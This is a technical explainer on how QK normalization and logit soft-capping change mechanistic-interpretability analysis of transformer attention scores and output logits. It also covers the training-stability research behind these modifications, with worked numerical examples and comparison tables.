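# QK normalization and logit soft-capping in transformer circuit analysis

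## How circuit analysis reads attention scores and output logits

QK normalization and logit soft-capping are two modifications of the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most large language models. QK normalization rescales the vectors in an attention head before the head compares them. Soft-capping passes a number through a bounded function to keep it within a fixed limit. Model builders use these modifications mainly to keep training stable. They also matter to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs by splitting it into circuits, small sets of components that together perform a recognizable step. The standard formulas for this analysis were developed for transformers that had neither modification.

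### The attention score as a bilinear form

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. It starts by looking up an embedding, a vector for each token. Attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, small networks that work on one position at a time) then take turns computing an output and adding it to that vector. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. With normalization included, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) writes one layer as

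h' = h + Attention(Norm(h)), then h_next = h' + MLP(Norm(h')).

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions, and each attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Write x_i for the residual stream vector at position i, and leave the normalization aside for a moment. A head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query q_i, and multiplies x_j by a matrix W_K to get a key k_j. Both have length d_head, much smaller than the width d_model of the residual stream. The attention score of the pair is their scaled dot product, and a softmax turns the scores of one query into positive weights that sum to 1:

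s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head, A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im).

The head averages information from the positions j with these weights, passes it through two further matrices (W_V and W_O) and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) / √d_head = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / √d_head.

The attention score can now be written without the query and key, as one fixed matrix, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, multiplied by a residual stream vector on each side. This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in either vector when the other is held fixed. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the QK circuit. The matrix is large but has low rank. The smallest model in *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on its open models of that name, has a residual stream of width 2304 and heads of size 256,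 so each W_QK is 2304 by 2304 with a rank of at most 256.

W_QK is fixed after training, so an analyst can study a head without running the model on any text. In a one-layer model, the residual stream entering the head holds only token embeddings, so the product W_E^T W_QK W_E (where W_E is the embedding matrix) gives a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues examined these tables for small models without MLPs and found that most heads were largely devoted to copying, meaning that they attend back to tokens that could plausibly come next and raise those tokens' probability. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its spectral analysis on the same product. However, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries per head, and in deeper layers the residual stream also contains the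 output of earlier layers, which the table omits.

Bilinearity also lets an analyst multiply the score out. If x_i is a sum of parts f_a and x_j is a sum of parts g_b, then

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a^T W_QK g_b / √d_head,

one term per pair of parts, and the terms add up to the score with nothing left over. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They obtained the parts from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a residual stream vector as a sum of a few feature vectors, often with a recognizable meaning, plus a bias and an error term. In one prompt the text mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt"; the model completes it with "Sally". Among the large terms in the heads responsible were pairs that matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions.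 When the researchers suppressed that feature on the key side, inside the QK circuits of those heads only, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. That is decent evidence that the terms track something the model uses, though they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get the effect. The expansion explains a score and not an attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all competing positions.

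W_Q and W_K also have no separate meaning. For any invertible d_head × d_head matrix M, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (M^-1)^T W_K leaves the product W_Q^T W_K unchanged, so the head behaves identically. For this reason, the documentation for the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module in TransformerLens, a widely used analysis library, calls queries and keys "somewhat arbitrary intermediate terms". The module also has an experimental routine that replaces the trained pair with a tidier one computed from the singular value decomposition of the product.

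A small case shows all of this with numbers. Let d_model = d_head = 2, and let

W_Q = [2 0; 0 1], W_K = [1 1; 0 1], so W_QK = W_Q^T W_K = [2 2; 0 1],

with a semicolon separating the rows. The query position holds x = (1, 2) and two key positions hold y = (1, 0) and z = (1, 1). The query is (2, 2), the keys are (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the dot products are 2 and 6. Dividing by √2 gives scores of 1.41 and 4.24, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.06 and 0.94. Now treat the two coordinates as two features. The 6 splits into 2 (first feature with first), 2 (first with second), 0 (second with first) and 2 (second with second). Finally, swap W_Q for the identity matrix and W_K for [2 2; 0 1]. The query becomes (1, 2) and the second key (4, 1), and their dot product is still 6. But the key has gone from length 2.24 to length 4.12, and the cosine of the angle between query and key has dropped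 from 0.95 to 0.65. In an unmodified head, the lengths of queries and keys and the angles between them are accidents of how the trained matrix happens to factor.

Most current models use rotary position embedding, which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced to make attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. The model groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If R_i is the rotation at position i, the score becomes x_i^T W_Q^T R_i^T R_j W_K x_j / √d_head, and R_i^T R_j equals R_(j-i), a rotation that depends only on the distance. The score is therefore still bilinear, but with a separate matrix W_Q^T R_(j-i) W_K for every distance. The rotations don't change the lengths of queries and keys, but they reduce the freedom in choosing W_Q and W_K,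 since M must now commute with the rotations.

### RMSNorm and the frozen denominator

The normalization set aside above stands, in most models, between the residual stream and the matrices W_Q and W_K. The common choice today is RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r(x), where r(x) = √(mean of the squared coordinates of x).

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and the gain γ is a learned vector with one multiplier per coordinate. With a gain of 1 everywhere, the vector (3, 4) has r = 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) has r = 35.4 and becomes the same output. Before the gain is applied, every output lies on a sphere of radius √n, where n is the number of coordinates. Implementations add a tiny constant under the root, which hardly ever matters.

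The gain γ doesn't need separate analysis. Multiplying by γ is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, and the next operation is multiplication by W_Q or W_K, so an analyst can merge the two into W_Q diag(γ) and W_K diag(γ). *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes RMSNorm followed by attention as equivalent to projection onto a sphere followed by attention with different parameters. The older LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean and adds a bias, and an analyst can fold both steps into neighbouring weights too.

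Division by r(x) does not fold, because r depends on the whole vector. After folding, the score reads

s_ij = x_i^T W'_QK x_j / (r_i r_j √d_head).

The usual convention is to run the model, record r_i and r_j, and then treat these denominators as constants. The expansion above still holds, and the feature-pair terms still add up exactly to the score that the model computed. Kamath and colleagues prescribe a step of this kind, linearizing the normalization before expanding the score. However, changing x_j also changes r_j, which the formula with fixed denominators doesn't account for. Since r_i divides all the scores of one query, it can make the attention weights flatter or more peaked but cannot reorder the keys. The key-side r_j can reorder them because it varies from key to key. Elhage and colleagues, who treat the scaling as a variable reweighting of paths through the model, identify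 another drawback, which is that paths through different sets of layers are no longer easy to compare.

### From the residual stream to the output logits

After the last layer the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one vector u_t for each vocabulary token t. The result is the output logit z_t, and a final softmax over all tokens gives the probabilities. The final residual stream x is a sum of contributions c: the embedding, every head's output, every MLP's output. With the gain folded into u_t and r frozen at its recorded value,

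z_t = u_t · x / r = Σ_c (u_t · c) / r.

Splitting a logit this way is called direct logit attribution. It measures how much each component contributed directly to token t's logit, but not its effect through later layers. The related logit lens applies the same unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents direct logit attribution as the version that isolates a single layer or head.

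Freezing the denominator can make a head's attributed share of a logit differ from the effect of removing that head. Suppose the embedding contributes (3, 0), one head contributes (0, 4), and u_t = (1, 1). The denominator is 3.54 and the logit is 7 / 3.54 = 1.98, of which the head's share is 1.13. Without the head, the denominator falls to 2.12 and the logit is 3 / 2.12 = 1.41. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit by 0.57, half of the head's attributed share. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two quantities for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences from the Pile, a large text collection. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the removal effect. In a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the gap was exactly 0%. The attributions add up to the logit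 in both models, but with LayerNorm a head's share is not a reliable measure of how much the logit would change if the head were deleted.

Some models also normalize a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, gives the attention step as h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)), with no normalization of the input. Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each sub-layer. In these models, a head's contribution to the residual stream is its raw output after the extra norm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a study of how models come to refuse harmful requests, reports that omitting this norm in OLMo 3, which has the same layout as OLMo 2, gave a per-head reconstruction of 3.05, where a faithful one gives 1. Multiplying each head's output by the gain divided by the recorded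 r brought it to 0.9999.

Adding a constant s to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, because the factor exp(s) cancels between numerator and denominator. A single logit therefore carries no information on its own, but the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes. Analysts therefore pick a right answer a and a wrong answer b and project each component's contribution onto u_a - u_b, which removes anything the component adds equally to both logits. When there is no natural pair to compare, they centre the unembedding by subtracting the vocabulary average from every u_t. TransformerLens does this by default, which changes the logits but not the log probabilities.

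The part of the logits that all tokens share can be large. In training runs modelled on Gemma 3 1B without a cap on the output logits, *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) found much larger raw logits when the common AdamW optimizer updated the output matrix, and traced the growth mainly to this shared shift. An analyst attributing raw logits in such a model could easily credit a component with a large contribution that has no effect on the prediction. The gap that Baroni and colleagues measured is for the correct token's logit alone, so it includes any rescaled common shift. Shift invariance also applies inside an attention head, where a term that adds the same amount to a query's score with every key doesn't change the attention weights.

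### Where the added parts sit

In the order of the forward pass, the modifications are these:

- QK normalization acts after the projections by W_Q and W_K and before the dot product: q becomes γ_q ⊙ q / r(q), and k becomes γ_k ⊙ k / r(k). *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives this formula for the per-head version, where each head has its own r. In the whole-layer version, which *SwiftQK* (2026) calls layerwise, the model computes one r over the concatenated queries of all heads, and another over the keys.
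- The attention cap acts on the score, before the attention softmax: s becomes c tanh(s/c), with c = 50 in Gemma 2.
- The output cap acts on the output logit, after the unembedding and before the final softmax: z becomes c tanh(z/c), with c = 30 in Gemma 2.

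## Why model builders normalize queries and keys or cap logits

Training can diverge when the numbers that enter a softmax grow too large. The loss climbs and doesn't come back down, which can waste weeks of computing time in a large run. QK normalization and the attention cap limit this growth in the attention softmax, and the output cap limits it in the softmax that produces the model's predictions.

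### Attention scores that grow without limit

Each attention score scales with both W_Q and W_K, so if training doubles both matrices, every score quadruples. This makes the attention weights more lopsided, because softmax depends on the absolute gaps between scores. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally et al., 2020) gives the example of three scores of 760, 752 and 750. They differ by only about 1%, but the first key gets 99.96% of the attention. Attention is then almost one-hot, with one key's weight near 1 and the rest near 0.

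Training has trouble undoing this because the head gets almost no gradient signal to move its attention elsewhere. The derivative of an attention weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 - A), which is at most 0.25 and only 0.0004 for the leading key in the example. But when two keys are nearly tied, the softmax is at its steepest, and with large W_Q and W_K a tiny change in the residual stream changes the scores a lot.

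In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) describe this failure in a vision transformer, a model that treats image patches as tokens. When they enlarged the model to around 8 billion parameters, the loss diverged after a few thousand steps. They traced the divergence to extremely large attention scores and almost one-hot attention weights. *QUEST* (2026) describes the same pattern in another vision model, where the largest scores rose rapidly before the run crashed at around 20,000 steps.

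Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, track the problem through the entropy of the attention weights, -Σ A log A. Entropy is log T when a head spreads its attention evenly over T positions, and 0 when attention is one-hot. They prove that it cannot fall below

log(1 + (T-1)β) + σ √(T(T-1)) β / (1 + (T-1)β), where β = exp(-σ √(T/(T-1))).

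Here σ is the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices (the most this product can stretch a vector), multiplied by the largest singular value of XX^T, where the rows of X are the input vectors. For 1,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 6.9, and the formula gives a lower bound of 6.4 at σ = 5, 0.48 at σ = 10 and 0.00004 at σ = 20. A head with a large σ can still attend broadly, since this is only a lower bound, but some inputs do reach it. Fairly modest growth in the weights is therefore enough to make a collapse possible.

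It is less clear whether sharp attention causes the instability or merely accompanies it. Zhai and colleagues tested this by suddenly multiplying all attention scores in a vision transformer by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate (the size of each training step) was still warming up, attention entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. This is decent causal evidence, but the intervention also makes the scores ten times as sensitive to every weight update.

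Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that the instability also occurs in a variant of attention without softmax, so one-hot attention can't be the whole explanation. Their measurements suggest that the scores grow because queries and keys get longer, not because they line up better. They suspect the problem is the scores' quadratic dependence on the weights.

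### Output logits that drift together

The second failure arises because adding the same constant to every output logit leaves the final softmax unchanged, so the ordinary training loss does not stop the logits from drifting together. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this drift in a transformer with only 2.4 million parameters, at a learning rate of 0.1. The logits became very negative towards the end of training and the loss diverged. Without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, this instability occurred at every model size they tested. Weight decay prevented it in their larger models.

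Rounding is one plausible way a harmless shift could become harmful. The number format bfloat16, common in training, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 512 and 1,024 in magnitude, it can represent only multiples of 4, so two logits near -1,000 that should differ by 1 can easily round to the same value.

*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) traces the logit drift to the unembedding matrix. The average logit is μ · h, where μ is the average of the unembedding vectors and h is the final normalized residual stream. If the vectors move away from the origin as a group, all the logits shift. Earlier work that the paper cites attributes this movement to how the Adam optimizer scales its updates.

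### From route planning to language models

The soft cap is older than the transformer. Gemma 2's developers credit it to Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016). Their paper, *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, describes training a recurrent network to find short tours through a set of cities. At each step, the network scores the cities and picks the next one from a softmax over those scores. *RLOR* (2023), a later software framework for such problems, writes the clipped score as C tanh(u), which lies between -C and C. Each available city's probability is then at least exp(-2C) times that of the most likely city, so the network always has some chance of picking it. This helps a system that learns by sampling different tours, but it has little to do with keeping a language model's training stable.

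QK normalization also began with a different aim, which was to improve translation for languages with little training data. Henry and colleagues thought a saturated softmax kept heads from learning diffuse attention patterns. They scaled each query and key to length 1, which turns the dot product into a cosine between -1 and 1. Scores in such a narrow range would make the softmax nearly flat, so they multiplied the cosine by a learned number, initialized at log2(L² - L), where L is close to the longest sequence length in the training data. For L = 75 this is about 12.4.

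Their method raised BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, by an average of 0.928 points. However, almost half of the gain came from Galician, which had just 10,000 training examples. The method also replaced a different normalization elsewhere in the network.

Djolonga and colleagues used the idea to prevent divergence, applying LayerNorm to queries and keys before the dot product. They credit this approach to unpublished work by Justin Gilmer and others. With this change, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without diverging.

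### What the stability experiments measured

Few research groups have the resources for repeated failed training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, so Wortsman and colleagues looked for the same failures in small models trained at unusually high learning rates. They trained GPT-2-style models of many sizes at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, for 100,000 steps by default. For each set of seven runs, they calculated the learning rate sensitivity, which is the average gap between each run's final loss and the lowest final loss of the seven. They counted a run that diverged as having made no progress.

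Without QK normalization, training failed at lower learning rates as models grew. Adding it let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3, though larger models were still more sensitive to the learning rate. Normalizing each head separately worked better than normalizing across the whole model dimension.

The researchers could also predict divergence. Every run whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000 had diverged, and a curve fitted to the smaller models implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one, and it diverged, with a largest score close to the predicted value. In a separate test, they forced the scores of a 10-million-parameter model to a chosen maximum. The loss began to worsen at around 1,000, and by 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention or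 MLP layers at all.

Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to compare remedies in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*. They trained an 830-million-parameter model at learning rates of 0.006, 0.008, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and recorded which runs converged. They then trained the most stable versions and the unmodified model on 200 billion tokens at an ordinary learning rate of 0.0003, and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

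| Change to the model | Highest learning rate that converged | Perplexity at the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 11.19 |
| All attention scores halved | 0.008 | not measured |
| Sigma-Reparam (described below) | 0.02 | not measured |
| Attention cap at 50 | 0.04 | 11.24 |
| QK normalization | 0.04 | 10.84 |
| QK normalization and attention cap | 0.06 | 11.00 |
| Normalization after the query, key and value projection instead of before it | 0.06 | 10.85 |

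The cap and QK normalization prevented divergence equally well, and combining them worked slightly better. At the ordinary learning rate, QK normalization improved perplexity by 0.35, while the cap made no significant difference. The confidence interval is ±0.1, so adding a cap to a normalized model brought no benefit at that rate and may have hurt slightly. The stability results are less precise than they look in the table, because each entry comes from a single random seed and the learning rates are far apart.

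In another of their tests, normalizing the outputs of the attention and MLP layers as well as the queries and keys did not make training more stable than normalizing the queries and keys alone, which suggests that the queries and keys were the main cause of the divergence.

There is less evidence from released models. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open model from the same family as OLMo 2, compared training runs with and without QK normalization. The normalized run had a slightly better training loss and avoided a large spike in the gradients. The final model uses QK normalization even though it reduced training throughput by almost 10%.

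The ablation in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* is harder to interpret because it combines two changes. Training became smoother after the developers added QK normalization and moved the other norms from the inputs of the attention and MLP layers to their outputs. Sebastian Raschka, who writes comparisons of language model architectures, calls it the best ablation he could find, but notes that it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The final OLMo 2 recipe also replaced an earlier limit on the size of queries, keys and values, and added z-loss, a penalty described below.

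### Which open models use them

The table covers several well-known models with open weights and distinguishes the per-head and whole-layer versions of QK normalization.

| Model | QK normalization | Attention cap | Output cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | none | none |
| Grok-1 | none | 30 | none |
| Gemma 2 | none | 50 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 | per head | none | none |
| OLMo 2 | whole layer | none | none |
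| OLMo 3 | whole layer | none | none |
| Qwen3 | per head | none | none |
| Qwen3-Next | per head, zero-centred variant | none | none |
| Kimi K2 | none (QK-Clip during training) | none | none |

*Gemma 2* reports ablations of several design choices, but not of the model's two caps. Google DeepMind then replaced the attention cap with QK normalization in Gemma 3, citing earlier work on training stability, including that of Djolonga and colleagues and Wortsman and colleagues, as inspiration. It reported no experiment testing the change. The change is consistent with the results of Rybakov and colleagues, who found that QK normalization matched the cap on stability and achieved better perplexity.

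Qwen3's developers say they added QK normalization to ensure stable training. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) compared the reference code for Qwen3 with Llama's and found that the change adds two lines and alters two. He also examined 40 technical reports on open models and found that only 19 of their 73 claims of architectural or training novelty came with a controlled comparison. A model builder's decision to adopt QK normalization is therefore weak evidence that it helped in that model.

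*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that attention scores kept growing in training runs that used OLMo 3's whole-layer version of QK normalization, and that per-head normalization prevented this. Raschka reports that Cohere left QK normalization out of its Tiny Aya model because the team found that it could interact badly with long contexts.

### Remedies that act only during training

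Some remedies change training but not the finished model's formulas. An analyst can then use the bilinear form and direct logit attribution exactly as in a model trained without those remedies.

Zhai and colleagues propose sigma-Reparam, which replaces each weight matrix W with (γ/σ(W)) W, where σ(W) is the largest singular value of W and γ is a learned number. The matrix can then grow only through γ, which tends to change smoothly. After training, a developer computes the resulting matrix once and stores it like any other. In an image classification test, seven of eight training configurations diverged with the standard recipe, while all eight converged with sigma-Reparam. Zhai and colleagues could also remove the norms in front of the attention and MLP layers. Without those norms, circuit analysts would also avoid most of the frozen denominators. In the comparison by Rybakov and colleagues,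 though, sigma-Reparam tolerated only half the learning rate that QK normalization did.

QK-Clip, from the developers of Kimi K2, rescales the weights directly. After each training step, it checks each head's largest attention score, S. If S exceeds a threshold τ, it multiplies that head's W_Q and W_K by √(τ/S). With τ = 100 and S = 400, both matrices shrink by half and the scores by a factor of four. Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed vector instead of full keys and values. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) explains that QK normalization suits this design poorly because it needs the full queries and keys, which the model avoids computing at inference.

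Anson and Aitchison propose limiting how fast the attention scores change instead of how large they are. To first order, a training step changes the score matrix by (Q ΔK^T + ΔQ K^T) / √d_head, so large queries amplify changes in the keys, and large keys amplify changes in the queries. They therefore set the learning rate of W_Q in inverse proportion to the size of W_K, and that of W_K in inverse proportion to the size of W_Q. In models with about 1 billion parameters, this method was as stable as QK normalization and trained about 10% faster, but its loss was slightly worse with standard attention. QK-Clip became unstable at the highest learning rate they tested. These runs lasted only 5,000 steps on one dataset, so they are weak evidence about full-length training.

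The usual remedy for drifting output logits is z-loss, which adds a small multiple of (log Z)² to the training loss, where Z is the sum of exp(z_t) over the vocabulary. This penalty is lowest when log Z is zero, so the logits are no longer free to drift. OLMo 2's developers use a weight of 0.00001. Wortsman and colleagues found that a weight of 0.0001 resolved the instability in their small models.

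Stollenwerk and colleagues prefer to remove the drift at its source. Their output-embedding centring has two versions. One subtracts the mean unembedding vector, μ, from every unembedding vector after each training step, and the other adds a penalty on the squared length of μ. They tested both against z-loss and an output cap of 30, in models with 16 to 221 million parameters and at the seven learning rates that Wortsman and colleagues used. For the largest model, learning rate sensitivity was 0.412 with no remedy, 0.109 with z-loss, 0.073 with the cap, 0.061 with subtraction and 0.056 with the penalty. The best achievable loss was practically the same for all of them. They trained without weight decay to isolate the effect, so the gaps may be smaller in an ordinary training run.

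TransformerLens also subtracts μ by default when it centres the unembedding of a finished model, so a model trained with this subtraction already has centred logits. In these small-scale results, such a model is about as stable as one with an output cap. Its logits also remain a plain sum of contributions once the analyst freezes the final norm.

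## What QK normalization does to the bilinear form

In an unmodified head, any attention score is a bilinear form that an analyst can compute from one fixed matrix, W_QK, and two residual stream vectors. QK normalization divides this form by the lengths of the query and the key, which vary from token to token.

### The normalized score, step by step

Take the per-head version with RMSNorm, as in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and write ‖q‖ for the length of a vector q. For query position i and key position j, the head does the following:

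1. It projects the residual stream to q = W_Q x_i and k = W_K x_j.
2. It divides each vector by its root mean square. For a vector of d_head coordinates, this is the length divided by √d_head, so q becomes √d_head q / ‖q‖ and k becomes √d_head k / ‖k‖.
3. It multiplies by the gains. Let G_q and G_k be the diagonal matrices that hold them.
4. It rotates the query by R_i and the key by R_j, as rotary position embedding requires.
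5. It takes the dot product, which is d_head · x_i^T W_Q^T G_q R_i^T R_j G_k W_K x_j / (‖q‖ ‖k‖).
6. It divides by √d_head.

Writing R for the relative rotation R_i^T R_j, the result is

s_ij = √d_head · x_i^T M x_j / (‖W_Q x_i‖ ‖W_K x_j‖), where M = W_Q^T G_q R G_k W_K.

*DNT* (2025), which describes a transformer with several extra normalization layers, writes the normalized query in the same form. The formula leaves out the small constant that RMSNorm adds under the square root. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this constant matters less as a vector's norm grows. With a constant of 10^-6, as in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), doubling a query whose root mean square is 1 changes RMSNorm's output by less than one part in a million.

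An analyst can merge the gain G_q into W_Q in the numerator, but the denominator must use W_Q without the gain, because the head normalizes the query before applying the gain. Code that overwrites W_Q with G_q W_Q and then computes the norm from the merged matrix gives the wrong score.

Without a rotation, only the product of the query gain and the key gain matters for each coordinate. A rotation by an angle θ mixes the two coordinates of a pair, and the block of G_q R G_k for that pair is

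[a₁b₁ cos θ, -a₁b₂ sin θ; a₂b₁ sin θ, a₂b₂ cos θ],

where a₁ and a₂ are the query gains and b₁ and b₂ the key gains. The two sets of gains then have separate effects, and M differs for every distance between the tokens.

*QK-Normed MLA* uses this split between fixed gains and varying lengths to save memory. It folds the key gain into a fixed matrix and stores one extra number per token and key head, the inverse of the key's root mean square. With 8 key heads and a compressed vector of 512 numbers per token, this adds 1.56% to the size of the stored vectors. In exact arithmetic, the scores match those from normalizing the full keys. To get exact scores from M, an analyst needs the same kind of number for each token and head, one for the key and one for the query.

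In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, QK normalization also cancels the scaling from the ordinary RMSNorm in front of the head. That RMSNorm divides x_i by r_i, which divides both the query and its length by r_i. QK normalization then divides the query by its length, so r_i cancels. On the key side, r_j cancels in the same way. The gain of the ordinary RMSNorm doesn't cancel, but it still folds into W_Q and W_K.

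QK normalization replaces the two frozen denominators of the unmodified score with ‖W_Q x_i‖ and ‖W_K x_j‖. This is an improvement in one respect. The old denominator r_j depended on the whole residual stream, including the directions that W_K maps to zero. What earlier layers write in those directions no longer affects the head's scores.

### When the larger dot product loses

Both denominators are positive, so each score has the same sign as its numerator x_i^T M x_j. A key with a positive numerator therefore gets more attention than one with a negative numerator, whatever the lengths are. When both numerators are positive, key A gets more attention than key B only if the ratio of A's numerator to B's is greater than the ratio of A's length to B's. The query's length can't change the order of the keys, just as r_i can't in an unmodified head.

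For example, suppose a head with d_head = 2, unit gains and no rotation has the query (1, 0) and the keys A = (3, 4) and B = (2, 0). Without QK normalization, the dot products are 3 and 2, and A gets the larger attention weight, 0.67. Normalization divides out the keys' lengths, 5 for A and 2 for B, so the scores depend only on the cosines with the query. A's cosine is 0.6 because its larger component is orthogonal to the query, while B's is 1. The normalized scores are 0.85 for A and 1.41 for B, which gives B the larger weight, 0.64.

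Adding (0, 2) to B gives (2, 2). Its dot product with the query is still 2, but its cosine falls to 0.71 and its weight to 0.54. Adding (0, 4) instead would lower the cosine to 0.45, and A would score higher. In a table of feature pairs built from the bilinear form, the added feature has an entry of zero for this query, yet it changes the score and can reverse the ranking. Such a feature moves the score towards zero when it lengthens the key, as here, and away from zero when it shortens the key by cancelling part of it. Splitting a normalized score among features therefore requires a rule for handling the denominator.

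In the same example, the score is no longer linear in the key. The key (2, 0) scores 1.41 by itself and (0, 2) scores 0, but their sum scores 1.00. Doubling a key also doesn't change its score.

In the first layer, where the residual stream holds only token embeddings, an analyst can still calculate a score for every pair of vocabulary tokens from the weights. The calculation uses M plus one query length and one key length per token. In later layers, the length of a key depends on what earlier layers have written in the directions W_K reads, so the weights alone don't determine which of two keys scores higher when their numerators have the same sign.

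Tao and colleagues tested whether trained models use key lengths. In language models with 190 million parameters, they swapped the lengths of keys between different texts at the same position, without changing the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model and by only 0.00012 in the model with QK normalization. This is good evidence that a standard model stores information about tokens in the lengths of their keys, at least at this small scale. A normalized model may still have this information, because it can weaken a token's key by adding a component orthogonal to the queries, as (0, 2) does to B.

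### The lost freedom to refactor

A head without QK normalization or rotary position embedding gives the same scores if its queries are multiplied by any invertible matrix N and its keys by (N^-1)^T. With rotary position embedding, N can only rotate and rescale each coordinate pair, which reduces its free parameters from 16,384 to 128 for a head of size 128. *FPTQuant* (2025) merges transforms of this kind into W_Q and W_K to make models easier to compress.

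QK normalization restricts the choice of basis even without rotary embedding. With unit gains, the score is √d_head times the cosine of the angle between query and key, so a change of basis must preserve these cosines. Suppose it multiplies queries by N and keys by P. Queries and keys at right angles must stay at right angles, which forces P to be a multiple of (N^-1)^T. N must also stretch every query by the same factor, or some cosines would change. Only rotations and reflections, possibly rescaled, do this. Conversely, *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that RMSNorm with a scalar gain commutes with every rotation and reflection.

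With QK normalization, the product W_Q^T W_K no longer determines a head's attention scores. In the earlier worked example for an unmodified head, W_Q = [2 0; 0 1] with W_K = [1 1; 0 1] gave the same scores, 1.41 and 4.24, as W_Q = I with W_K = [2 2; 0 1], because both pairs have the same product. With QK normalization, the first pair gives scores of 1.00 and 1.34, while the second gives 0.63 and 0.92.

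The experimental refactoring routine in TransformerLens, which is off by default, would therefore generally change the scores of a head with QK normalization.

In an unmodified head, doubling W_Q requires halving W_K to keep the attention logits the same. With per-head QK normalization, doubling either matrix has no effect because the normalization divides the factor out. The overall size of W_Q or W_K therefore does not indicate how strongly a head attends.

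*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that the arbitrary scales of W_Q and W_K can change which heads a pruning method removes. Some methods rank heads by the size of their weight gradients and remove the lowest. Multiplying W_Q by c and W_K by 1/c leaves the model's output unchanged, but it divides the gradient of W_Q by c and multiplies that of W_K by c. Kim rescaled the heads of a sentiment classifier this way and pruned 22 heads from each version. The two selections differed in four heads, and the pruned models reached accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%, the largest gap in 14 such tests. Per-head QK normalization doesn't fix the problem, because each matrix can still be rescaled without changing the output.

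Unequal gains remove most of the remaining freedom to transform queries and keys. *WUSH-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, shows that a matrix can pass through the normalization only if it is orthogonal and commutes with the diagonal matrix of gains. With rotary embedding and gains that have no special pattern, such a matrix can only flip the signs of whole coordinate pairs. This assumes that the gains stay fixed. The trained coordinates of queries and keys are therefore no longer arbitrary, apart from these signs and the overall scale of W_Q and W_K.

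QK normalization makes some comparisons between heads safer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) criticizes a method that multiplies the key matrices of two heads and interprets the singular values of the product. Without QK normalization, an arbitrary change of basis alters those singular values. QK normalization allows only changes of basis that multiply them all by a common factor, so the objection mostly no longer applies.

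### Singular values, key biases and composition scores

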